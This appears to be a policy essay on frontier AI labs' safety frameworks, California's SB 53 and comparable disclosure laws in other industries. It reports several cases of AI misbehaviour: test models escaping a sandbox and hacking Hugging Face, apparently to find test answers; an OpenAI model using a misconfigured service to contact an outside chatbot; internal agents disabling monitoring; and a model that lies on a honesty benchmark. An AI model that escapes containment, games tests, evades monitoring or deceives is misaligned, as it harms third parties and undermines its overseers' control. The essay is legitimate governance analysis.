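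On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the model. In August it had written that staff should pause any activity that set off a top-priority alert they couldn't dismiss within 30 minutes. If this was such an alert, OpenAI missed its own target. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two more barriers.

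These measures are stricter than anything in the 2025 framework, but OpenAI described them in blog posts as its current practice, which binds it less than a promise would. OpenAI could drop the 35-second limit without revising its framework.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has separated its voluntary framework from its legal one. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code. That document leaves the Preparedness Framework to cover practices that go beyond legal requirements. The promise to halt development of a Critical model may therefore fall outside SB 53's duty to comply, like the promises in Anthropic's RSP.

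### Google DeepMind's late documents and changing thresholds

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card (Google's term for a system card). It said the release was "experimental" and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. About three weeks later, it published a short card with little information on dangerous capabilities, and it added more afterwards. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them.

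Google weakened its disclosure, though not necessarily its testing. No transparency law applied, and Google didn't cite its rivals as a reason. It is reasonable to suspect that competition contributed, because Google released a leading model to users before it was ready to publish the evidence that the model was safe, but the public record doesn't establish that competition played a role.

A similar dispute arose after SB 53 took effect. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". When Gallagher asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done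 further safety evaluations.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects Deep Think had been running on this model from the start. The evidence is circumstantial, since letting a model reason for longer can also raise its score. If Gallagher is right, Google made a new frontier model available for seven days without the report that SB 53 requires at launch.

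Google DeepMind's framework has become looser in some ways and stricter in others. Version 2.0, from February 2025, said that Google might adopt some measures only if other developers adopted similar ones. Version 3.0, published that September, made the threshold for AI research harder to reach, but it also added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework. METR lists version 3.0 among the frameworks with conditions for halting both deployment and development.

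By Zhu's count, version 3.1, from April 2026, mostly strengthened existing commitments, whereas version 3.0 had mostly weakened, removed or relocated them. SB 53 took effect between the two versions, which is consistent with the law having helped, but two revisions by one company can't establish that it did.

### xAI's missed deadlines and its limit on dishonesty

xAI was the slowest of the four to write a framework. The draft it published for the Seoul deadline in February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher. xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months, let that date pass without publicly acknowledging it, and published a fuller version in August. This was a failure to keep a promise, but there wasn't yet much of a framework to loosen.

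Nolan notes that the EU AI Act began to require such policies the same month, August 2025. The timing suggests that a legal duty may have led xAI to finish the document when the Seoul promise hadn't, although xAI might have finished it then anyway.

In its August framework, xAI made an unusually precise commitment not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models say things they don't believe. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that coding models often act on their own, which if anything makes a tendency to lie more dangerous.

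xAI broke its own limit on model dishonesty within days of publishing it, unless the framework exempted coding models. It is only an inference that competition was the reason. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, had a dishonesty score of 49%, just under the limit. xAI either made the model more honest because of the rule or did only as much as it needed to pass. Either would be an effect of a numerical limit, and one that outsiders could check in a way they can't check whether OpenAI has "sufficiently" minimised a risk.

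Elsewhere, xAI committed to less. Its framework, as quoted by METR, sets out thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". In METR's comparison, xAI's is the only one of the four frameworks without conditions for halting development.

Zhu found no explanation of xAI's later revisions, including the large one of 30 June 2026. This alone doesn't show that xAI broke the law, because Zhu's data end in July, possibly before SB 53's 30-day deadline for a justification.

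### Meta's comparisons with other models

Meta published its first framework in February 2025, in time for the Seoul deadline. Its strongest promise was to stop development at the highest risk level if Meta couldn't mitigate the risk.

Meta's thresholds, as METR quotes them, depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model could already enable the same catastrophe, Meta could argue that its own model didn't uniquely enable it. This would work like OpenAI's competitor clause, except that Meta wouldn't have to make a public announcement. OpenAI avoids this problem in its biology threshold by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, so the standard doesn't weaken as other companies release more capable models.

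A month later, Meta deleted the words "match or" from its framework without announcing the change. The deletion meant that a developer catching up with its rivals could build an equally dangerous model outside the framework's scope. No other change by these four developers weakened a framework as quietly, and Meta made it before any transparency law applied. It is not known why Meta made the edit or what role competition played, though the edit would have helped a company trying to catch up.

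Meta published the second version of its framework in April 2026, after SB 53 took effect. In it, Meta openly relaxed its ban on releasing high-risk models and now allows release if safeguards reduce the risk enough. The change brings Meta close to OpenAI's approach and is defensible, since release decisions should take good safeguards into account. Meta also added 57 commitments in the same revision, some of which may matter more than the rule it relaxed.

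### What a law like SB 53 would have changed

These four companies weakened their safety commitments most clearly before SB 53 took effect, with some exceptions. The best-known changes, such as OpenAI's competitor clause, were public from the start. The unannounced changes were mostly smaller, and outsiders found them by comparing versions of the text. The table applies SB 53 to the main episodes as if it had been in force throughout. It assumes that each company's revenue was high enough for the law's framework rules to apply, and that each company used its voluntary framework to comply.

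| Episode | In force at the time? | Role of competition | Effect of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adds a competitor clause, April 2025 | No | Documented | Exposes it, but OpenAI had already published it |
| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion, April 2025 | No | Inferred | Leaves it mostly untouched, since the law covers only catastrophic risk |
| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, March 2025 | No | Inferred | Prohibits it, unless the release was mainly for testing |
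| Google DeepMind loosens its AI research threshold, September 2025 | No | Inferred | Exposes it, with a justification |
| Google updates Deep Think, February 2026 | Yes | Inferred | Prohibits it if this was a new or substantially modified model without a report |
| xAI misses its deadlines, 2025 | No | Inferred | Prohibits it |
| xAI releases a model above its dishonesty limit, August 2025 | No | Inferred | Probably prohibits it, if the model was large enough |
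| Meta narrows its framework's scope, March 2025 | No | Inferred | Exposes it and largely cancels its effect |
| Meta allows some high-risk models to be released, April 2026 | Yes | Inferred | Exposes it, with a justification |
| OpenAI slows training and cancels a release, August–September 2026 | Yes | OpenAI slowed despite competition | Leaves it untouched |

Meta's edit is the only case where SB 53 would have protected the substance of a commitment. Meta could still have deleted the two words, but the law would have required a framework for any model above its computing threshold, even one far behind competitors' models.

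In the other prohibited episodes, a document was missing or a company didn't follow a precise rule. A missing document is easy to notice, and a law with penalties is well suited to preventing it. Precise rules are more of a problem, because xAI could have avoided a violation by writing a vaguer limit. OpenAI's promise to halt development was vague enough that even its critics couldn't say for certain whether the company had broken it.

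SB 53 also didn't require OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, the most costly restraint in the table. The law's public reports are due when a developer releases a model, so OpenAI didn't have to publish one for Astra after cancelling it. The public learned the reason for the cancellation from a newspaper interview that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, chose to give.

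## The California law's first year

By early December 2026, eleven months after SB 53 took effect, there was no public record of any penalty under it, although a watchdog group had twice accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. California sued OpenAI in November, but press accounts of the suit mention only older laws.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

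OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first model to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described the release as part of an effort to regain the lead in AI coding, so OpenAI had a competitive reason not to delay it.

OpenAI's framework called for safeguards in case models with High cybersecurity capability deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had launched the model without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI violated SB 53, which had begun requiring developers to follow their own frameworks about five weeks earlier.

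OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said the framework required the extra safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the system card it published with the model. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group indicated that the model lacked such autonomy, though OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxies. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

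Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and wrote that the requirement "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Even if it was ambiguous, SB 53 would have let OpenAI clarify the framework before the launch, as long as it published the new wording and a justification within 30 days. Instead, OpenAI put the narrower reading in the system card of the model that benefited from it.

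In the simple games described earlier, a developer could loosen a safeguard secretly or announce a revision. It can also reinterpret its promise, which may do it less harm than either. The developer doesn't admit to a breach or publish a weaker framework, and its critics have to argue about the promise's grammar. OpenAI may have intended the narrower rule all along, but outsiders can't check.

The framework's ambiguity wouldn't necessarily protect OpenAI in court, because SB 53's exception for reasonable, good-faith mistakes covers misleading statements, not the duty to comply. A judge would have to decide what the framework required. The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. It has announced no action over the release since. Because no judge has considered the question, developers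 still don't know how strictly a court would read a vague framework.

### Legal frameworks and voluntary ones

Anthropic had already made this kind of dispute less likely for its best-known promises by keeping them out of its legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. When it introduced the framework in December 2025, Anthropic said it covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, AI sabotage and loss of control. The framework sorts models into tiers by capability and explains how Anthropic reduces the risks, protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic said the RSP would instead describe what it considered best practice, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements".

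The RSP still contained the pause commitment then, but Anthropic's description of the Frontier Compliance Framework mentions no promise to pause. When Anthropic replaced the pause commitment in February 2026, it also put the replacements, including its Risk Reports and two conditional promises to delay a model, in the RSP. Anthropic still calls the RSP "our voluntary framework" in the July 2026 version.

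OpenAI made the same division on 28 May 2026. In February, the Midas Project had treated OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as legally binding, and OpenAI's reported reply was about what the framework meant, not whether the law applied to it. Since May, OpenAI's designated framework under SB 53 has been its Frontier Governance Framework, which it designed to meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and Europe.

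| | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those released to outsiders, and some used internally | Also models still in development |
| If safeguards fall short | Don't deploy the model | Don't deploy it; halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| If a rival lacks safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may lower its own, under certain conditions |
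| Manipulation | Covered, but with no defined tiers | Not tracked |
| Loss of control | Covered, with mostly "exploratory" tiers | No separate category |

In some ways, the legal document matches or goes further than the voluntary framework. It covers manipulation, a risk close to the one OpenAI stopped tracking in its voluntary framework in 2025, and it has no competitor clause. Some of its thresholds are also the same. For example, the second of its three biological tiers uses the same test as High capability in the voluntary framework.

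However, OpenAI promised less about what it would do when a model crossed a threshold. It will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above "acceptable" levels, but it decides what is acceptable and could take rivals' models into account. It "may" seek advice from outside experts. It will publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update, the longest delay SB 53 allows.

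SB 53 therefore doesn't seem to bind either company to its more ambitious promises, because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay and OpenAI's promise to halt development are both in the voluntary documents. The ban on misleading statements still applies to those documents. The Attorney General might also argue that part of the Preparedness Framework is binding, because OpenAI refers readers to it for details of how it makes deployment decisions. But this argument is weak because OpenAI has named a different document as its legal framework.

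This arrangement fits the earlier prediction that developers will be more cautious about promises a state can enforce. It isn't proof, because OpenAI attributed the new document to emerging legal requirements in general, and the EU Code gave the company a separate reason to write one. Still, the timing is suggestive. Critics accused OpenAI of breaking the law by not following its Preparedness Framework, and less than four months later the company gave the legal role to a document with fewer firm promises.

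### The missing risk tiers

Critics tried to hold OpenAI to even the more cautious document. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 14 September that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three more times. OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the system cards had a section for any of the new framework's four risk categories. OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework instead, and said it was "confident" that it was complying with the law.

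The accusation about tiers is weaker than it first appears, because OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and didn't clearly promise to publish the result.

The accusation about loss of control is stronger. In its legal framework, OpenAI says it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm from loss of control, and publishes details of its risk assessments when it launches a model. An assessment under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for this risk, could leave it out. OpenAI could respond that it published tests of whether Astra could evade monitoring, which bear on the same risk. Nobody has settled whether those tests satisfy the legal framework.

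In this episode, SB 53 worked roughly as its supporters hoped, up to a point. OpenAI had to publish a framework and reports on its models, and a small nonprofit found an apparent gap between them within two weeks of Astra's launch. Tyler Johnston, the nonprofit's founder, stressed how little the law requires, since companies only have to follow rules they choose themselves. But his group can't sue for penalties under SB 53, and the Attorney General has not publicly acted on the complaint.

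### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could hack. OpenAI meant to confine the models to an isolated environment, but they got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it to the test. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

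SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the incident, mainly because nobody was hurt. The law waives the injury requirement when a model deceives its developer, but not in tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* counts OpenAI's test as one of these.

That reading is debatable. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but it hadn't told them to leave the test environment, so the test arguably wasn't designed to provoke what they did. The state nevertheless said the incident fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

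The outcome fits poorly with the law's stated purpose. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) states in its findings that incident reports would keep authorities promptly informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A model that escapes from a test and attacks another company is a good example of such a risk. Even if the incident had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to tell only the Office of Emergency Services, not the public.

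The law's other reporting duties didn't fill the gap. One of the models was unreleased, so it didn't need a transparency report, and developers' summaries of internal risks are confidential.

OpenAI's duty to comply with its legal framework might have applied. In the framework, OpenAI says its environments "are continuously monitored" and that it runs models in sandboxes with restricted outside access by default. As The Next Web reported, OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped. The Attorney General could argue that this broke the framework. OpenAI could reply that the passage is about protecting models from theft, and that the framework mainly covers models it has already released.

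OpenAI disclosed the incident without a legal duty to do so. It had disclosed a separate escape the day before, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes soon afterwards. Voluntary disclosure therefore worked to some extent, although the victim had already announced the attack, so OpenAI would have had trouble keeping quiet about it.

KQED asked how often models had gone rogue at companies that chose not to mention it. California's complaint against OpenAI later provided a partial answer. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

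### Why OpenAI asked for a stronger law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor these models for potentially serious incidents and to strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development.

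This went beyond transparency, because OpenAI was asking the state to require particular safety measures. But its definition of an incident was narrow, covering conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face hack would have qualified. A model that disabled monitoring within OpenAI might not, although this would be an obvious warning sign. OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

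OpenAI said it wanted to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry". It also had a more self-interested reason, because it had already accepted delays and higher computing costs to monitor its own models, and a law would make its largest rivals do the same. Anthropic made a similar argument about a level playing field in 2025, but OpenAI asked for a common standard of conduct as well as disclosure.

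Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI had made a similar point in 2025, when it warned Newsom that early-stage companies often couldn't absorb the costs of regulation. The worry is premature as long as the framework duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and Kimura acknowledged that the protections might be necessary anyway.

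Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, also seems to have become less satisfied with it. He told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong, though he didn't consider the work finished. By September, Pho reported, he was saying that Newsom should have signed the earlier and stricter SB 1047.

### California's lawsuit

Other states reacted to the break-in before California announced a formal investigation. In a letter of 3 August published by the Iowa Department of Justice (2026), fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop running such tests until it showed it could control them. They also demanded that it not punish whistleblowers. None of the fifteen states had a law like SB 53, so the attorneys general cited consumer-protection and data-privacy laws.

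California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. His office added that it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The same day, Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) quoted him as saying that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

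Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His announcement, the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major lab had identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet ruled.

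The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law. Neither Xinhua nor Boone mentions SB 53 among the grounds, though a breach of SB 53 could in principle count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

SB 53 provides only for penalties, but under the older laws Bonta is also asking for court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The penalties under the older laws are much smaller, at most $2,500 per violation compared with $1 million under SB 53. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each of the two defendants would owe at most $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI.

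Bonta claims in the suit that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. If he wins, developers will have a stronger reason not to quietly break such promises, including those in voluntary documents such as the RSP. But developers already faced this legal risk before 2026, and attorneys general in states with no AI safety law threatened OpenAI with similar claims. The most serious enforcement action of SB 53's first year is therefore evidence that the law added less than its supporters expected. Supporters could reply that it made officials pay more attention to the industry, which is plausible but hard to show.

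### The federal intervention in June

The federal government affected releases more directly in 2026 than California did. In June, the Trump administration limited how Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. ARI calls the result a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". According to an October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July.

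This makes it hard to credit SB 53 for developers' caution in the second half of the year. By the time OpenAI slowed its training in August and cancelled a release in September, it had learned that the federal government could delay its products. It had also been through the Hugging Face incident, received the letter from the fifteen attorneys general and begun preparing to sell shares. Each of these probably gave it a stronger reason for caution than a $1 million fine.

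January to May offers a somewhat cleaner test of the California law, and the results aren't encouraging. In those months Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, OpenAI defended a narrow reading of its framework, and Meta relaxed its ban on releasing high-risk models. The main exception was Google DeepMind, which mostly strengthened its commitments in April. But five months is a short time for a new law to change behaviour, and nobody knows what the companies would have done without it.

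The intervention may also have changed the incentives that SB 53 relies on. If officials can block a model they consider dangerous, a developer that publishes alarming test results risks having the release blocked. That could make developers more careful, but it could also make them less candid. A licensing system might weaken the pressure to race, at least among American companies, if it delayed all of them by about the same amount. But the June intervention affected two companies differently, and neither could have predicted the delay from its own framework or from a published federal standard.

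### Proposals to fix the law

Newsom's administration published recommendations for a much stronger law on 18 November, two days after Bonta sued OpenAI. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state set minimum standards for all AI companies. Companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also have to report more incidents and keep a verified way to shut down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input.

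Four outside experts advised on the recommendations, including Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI developers. The recommendations aren't law, and Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so the legislature and his successor would have to adopt them.

Newsom had already signed two bills that would help with independent testing. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The version of SB 813 that an Assembly committee considered in July also concerned a state commission on AI standards and safety (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026).

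As the governor's office describes them, the two laws make auditors available and more trustworthy, but they don't require frontier developers to hire one. The November recommendations would add that requirement. Legislators removed compliance audits from the 2025 draft of SB 53. According to the California State Assembly analysis of that draft, the audits would have started later to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The state is now trying to build that industry first.

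ARI's six conditions for a federal law overlap with these recommendations. ARI says developers shouldn't set safety standards alone, and a government agency should have the final authority to set and enforce them. Frontier models should have to pass substantive tests before release, independent assessors should verify compliance, and the law should define a procedure for restricting dangerous models. A federal law should override state laws only if it meets the other five conditions, and then only narrowly.

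ARI differs from California on who should do the checking. It argues that a private market for independent assessment doesn't exist yet, so the government must do most of the assessing at first. That seems right for frontier models, because few outside organisations have the necessary expertise and many of those depend on developers for access.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, also suggests how California should put SB 53 into practice. It examines which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how the state should sort through incident reports. It concludes that California needs better ways to evaluate models, fuller reporting of serious incidents and a response to recursive self-improvement.

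| Gap in SB 53 | Proposed remedy | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers choose their own standards | Government sets a minimum | Governor of California, ARI |
| Nobody has to verify compliance | Mandatory independent assessment, using auditors under SB 813 and AB 1405 | Governor of California; ARI, with government assessors at first |
| Many incidents in testing go unreported | Wider incident reporting; monitoring during training | Governor of California, Ziosi; OpenAI for monitoring |
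| The state can't stop a dangerous model | Emergency shutdown orders, or a defined procedure for restricting deployment | Governor of California, ARI |
| Developers could automate AI research with few limits | Power to cap recursive self-improvement | Governor of California |

The shutdown proposal revives part of SB 1047. According to the California State Assembly analysis, the 2025 draft of SB 53 treated a developer's ability to shut down its models only as something to disclose, whereas SB 1047 would have required developers to have that ability. The June intervention is also a reason to define the emergency power carefully. ARI wants clear procedures partly so that enforcement doesn't depend on "political whims", and state officials could abuse a vaguely limited emergency power just as federal officials could.

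Minimum standards would do the most to stop developers from weakening their safety commitments, because developers could no longer set commitments below them. But a developer whose commitments exceed the minimum could still weaken them and explain why later. The governor's summary doesn't propose a waiting period before a weaker framework takes effect, or the list of individual changes that Zhu recommends. Both would be much easier to introduce than a set of technical standards.

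### The case for keeping disclosure first

Supporters of a disclosure-first law accept that SB 53 is incomplete. Ziosi and her co-authors call it a critical first step. They argue that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and publish evidence about them. The government can check their claims and write better rules later. In 2025, Anthropic similarly preferred disclosure to what it called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

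The Hugging Face incident unexpectedly supports this view to some extent. The definition of a critical safety incident is one of the more prescriptive parts of SB 53, and it was out of date within seven months. Legislators who failed to anticipate that models under test would attack other companies might also have chosen the wrong safety standards. A law that a regulator can update would work better for unforeseen risks than detailed rules in a statute.

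Published frameworks have also helped critics. The Midas Project could make specific accusations against OpenAI only because the company had written down what it would do. If the state replaced these frameworks with a short list of minimum requirements, developers might publish less about anything not on the list, and outsiders would have fewer promises to hold them to.

The argument is weaker on the evidence that SB 53 has produced. Most of what the public learned about escaping models in 2026 came from the company that OpenAI's models attacked, from voluntary announcements and from a subpoena. The law may have given officials more information in confidential reports, but it didn't require a report on the year's most important incident. So far, trusting developers has worked better than verifying what they say, though they haven't always deserved that trust.

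Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar now works at Anthropic, Dean Ball at OpenAI and Michael Chen at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports under SB 53. The report's reasoning can be judged on its merits, but some of the people who favour disclosure first now work for companies that would have to comply with stricter rules.

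The evidence dilemma is most serious for technical standards, where a bad rule could last for years. It is a much weaker reason to delay wider incident reporting and compliance audits, because the state can ask what went wrong and check whether a developer kept its promises before it knows which safeguards work best. California could make both changes in 2027 while it decides on minimum standards.

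## What disclosure laws did in other industries

SB 53 is too new to show what happens once a disclosure duty becomes routine. Chemical companies, water suppliers, drug developers and websites have published promises or compulsory reports for much longer, and researchers have measured how some of them behaved. These industries differ from AI in obvious ways, but the mechanism (who read the disclosures and what those readers could do about them) might carry over.

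### A chemical industry code without sanctions

American chemical companies created a voluntary program called Responsible Care in 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people a few years earlier, and the public blamed the whole industry. The share of people who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

Every member of the main trade association had to adopt the program, which listed more than 100 management practices. Like AI developers, the companies set their own targets. For example, each had to keep reducing its waste but decided by how much. Each company also assessed its own progress every year, and the program didn't require anyone outside the company to check the assessment. In the program's first decade, the association expelled no members for falling short.

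King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members reduced their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions data that federal law required factories to report. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level predicted for its size and line of business.

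Companies that polluted more than predicted were more likely to join the program. Members also improved more slowly than non-members relative to their sectors, although this difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. In a separate comparison, the annual rate of improvement rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members weren't generally getting dirtier, but there is no sign that the program made them cleaner.

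King and Lenox suggest that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen" that makes careful and careless companies look alike, so a careless company can join for the sake of its reputation and skip the work. They also acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more fully.

This is evidence against relying on voluntary safety frameworks that nobody checks, and to that extent it supports a law. But King and Lenox concluded that "informed outsiders" may be needed to impose sanctions, and SB 53 adds penalties without requiring outside verification.

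King and Lenox could find the problem only because a separate law made factories report how many pounds of each chemical they released. AI developers publish no comparable measure of catastrophic risk, and they don't all run the same tests. If some safety frameworks hide poor safety practices, researchers will have a much harder time showing it.

The industry eventually tightened Responsible Care. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry as replying to the research that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. So public evidence of failure can improve a voluntary code, but here it came about a decade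 after the code was introduced.

### Water reports that customers may not have read

In 1996, Congress required community water suppliers to send or offer their customers an annual report on contaminants in the water and any violations of federal limits. The first reports, covering 1998, came out in 1999. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report to households. Smaller suppliers could publish it locally, and those serving 500 or fewer could instead provide it on request. Suppliers already had to report violations to the state, so the main change was that customers would also learn about them.

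Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 drinking water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They compared large suppliers, which had to mail their reports, with smaller ones, which didn't. Before 1998, the large suppliers averaged about one violation every two years. According to their summary, *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, mailing the reports reduced large suppliers' total violations by 30% to 44% and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

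*Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022) later extended the analysis to 46,900 suppliers across the country. It matched suppliers that had to publish a report with similar ones small enough to be exempt. The requirement to publish reduced health violations by about 33%. The effect appeared immediately and lasted until at least 2001, when the data end.

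The national result has some weaknesses. It disappeared in one check that excluded suppliers serving more than 10,000 people, so the larger suppliers may account for much of the effect. Government auditors found that states correctly reported only about 76% of health violations to the federal database. Earlier research also found that some suppliers timed or chose their water samples to avoid detecting violations, and Baker and colleagues couldn't rule that out here.

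The two studies explain the improvement differently. In 2008, Bennear and Olmstead thought political pressure was the most likely cause, because customers couldn't easily switch suppliers but could complain to local officials, and suppliers learned nothing from compiling data they already had. The national study made this less convincing, because it found that mailing the report had no consistent effect beyond that of publishing it, and that suppliers responded much the same whatever their customers' income, race or politics. Baker and colleagues therefore think it more likely that having to publish violations every year led suppliers to improve their internal processes. They had no data on those processes, so they couldn't test this directly.

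It would also fit with how little customers could learn from many of the reports. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *Poor accessibility of water utilities' consumer confidence reports* reviewed 268 of them and found that they communicated risk poorly.

The water studies are encouraging for AI because disclosure seems to have worked without customers switching suppliers. Most people who use a chatbot will never read its developer's safety framework, but the studies suggest that publishing it can still be useful. Having to write a system card might lead managers to notice a risk that nobody had tested, much as a water supplier might fix a recurring fault before it had to tell customers about it again. This effect would be largest at developers that published little before the law.

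However, water suppliers reported how their water compared with about 90 federal limits, which they couldn't change. A supplier with too much bacteria in its water couldn't raise the limit, whereas an AI developer can raise its own thresholds. Bennear and Olmstead describe disclosure as a complement to the existing pollution limits, not a replacement.

Water suppliers are also local monopolies, so a supplier that spent an extra month fixing its treatment plant didn't lose customers to a rival that skipped the work. The case for AI transparency laws is that they protect safety work from competition. The water studies can't test that because the suppliers faced almost no competition.

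### Clinical trial results and fines that never came

A 2007 American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. Sponsors had often left trials, especially disappointing ones, unpublished, which made treatments look better than they were. A federal rule settled which trials the law covered only in January 2017. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each overdue trial.

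Results from the first trials under the clarified rule were due in January 2018. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials they could identify as due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 1,722 (41%) on time and 2,686 (64%) in total. The on-time share had stopped rising in July 2018. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time share, at 31%. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines, but found no sign that it had collected any.

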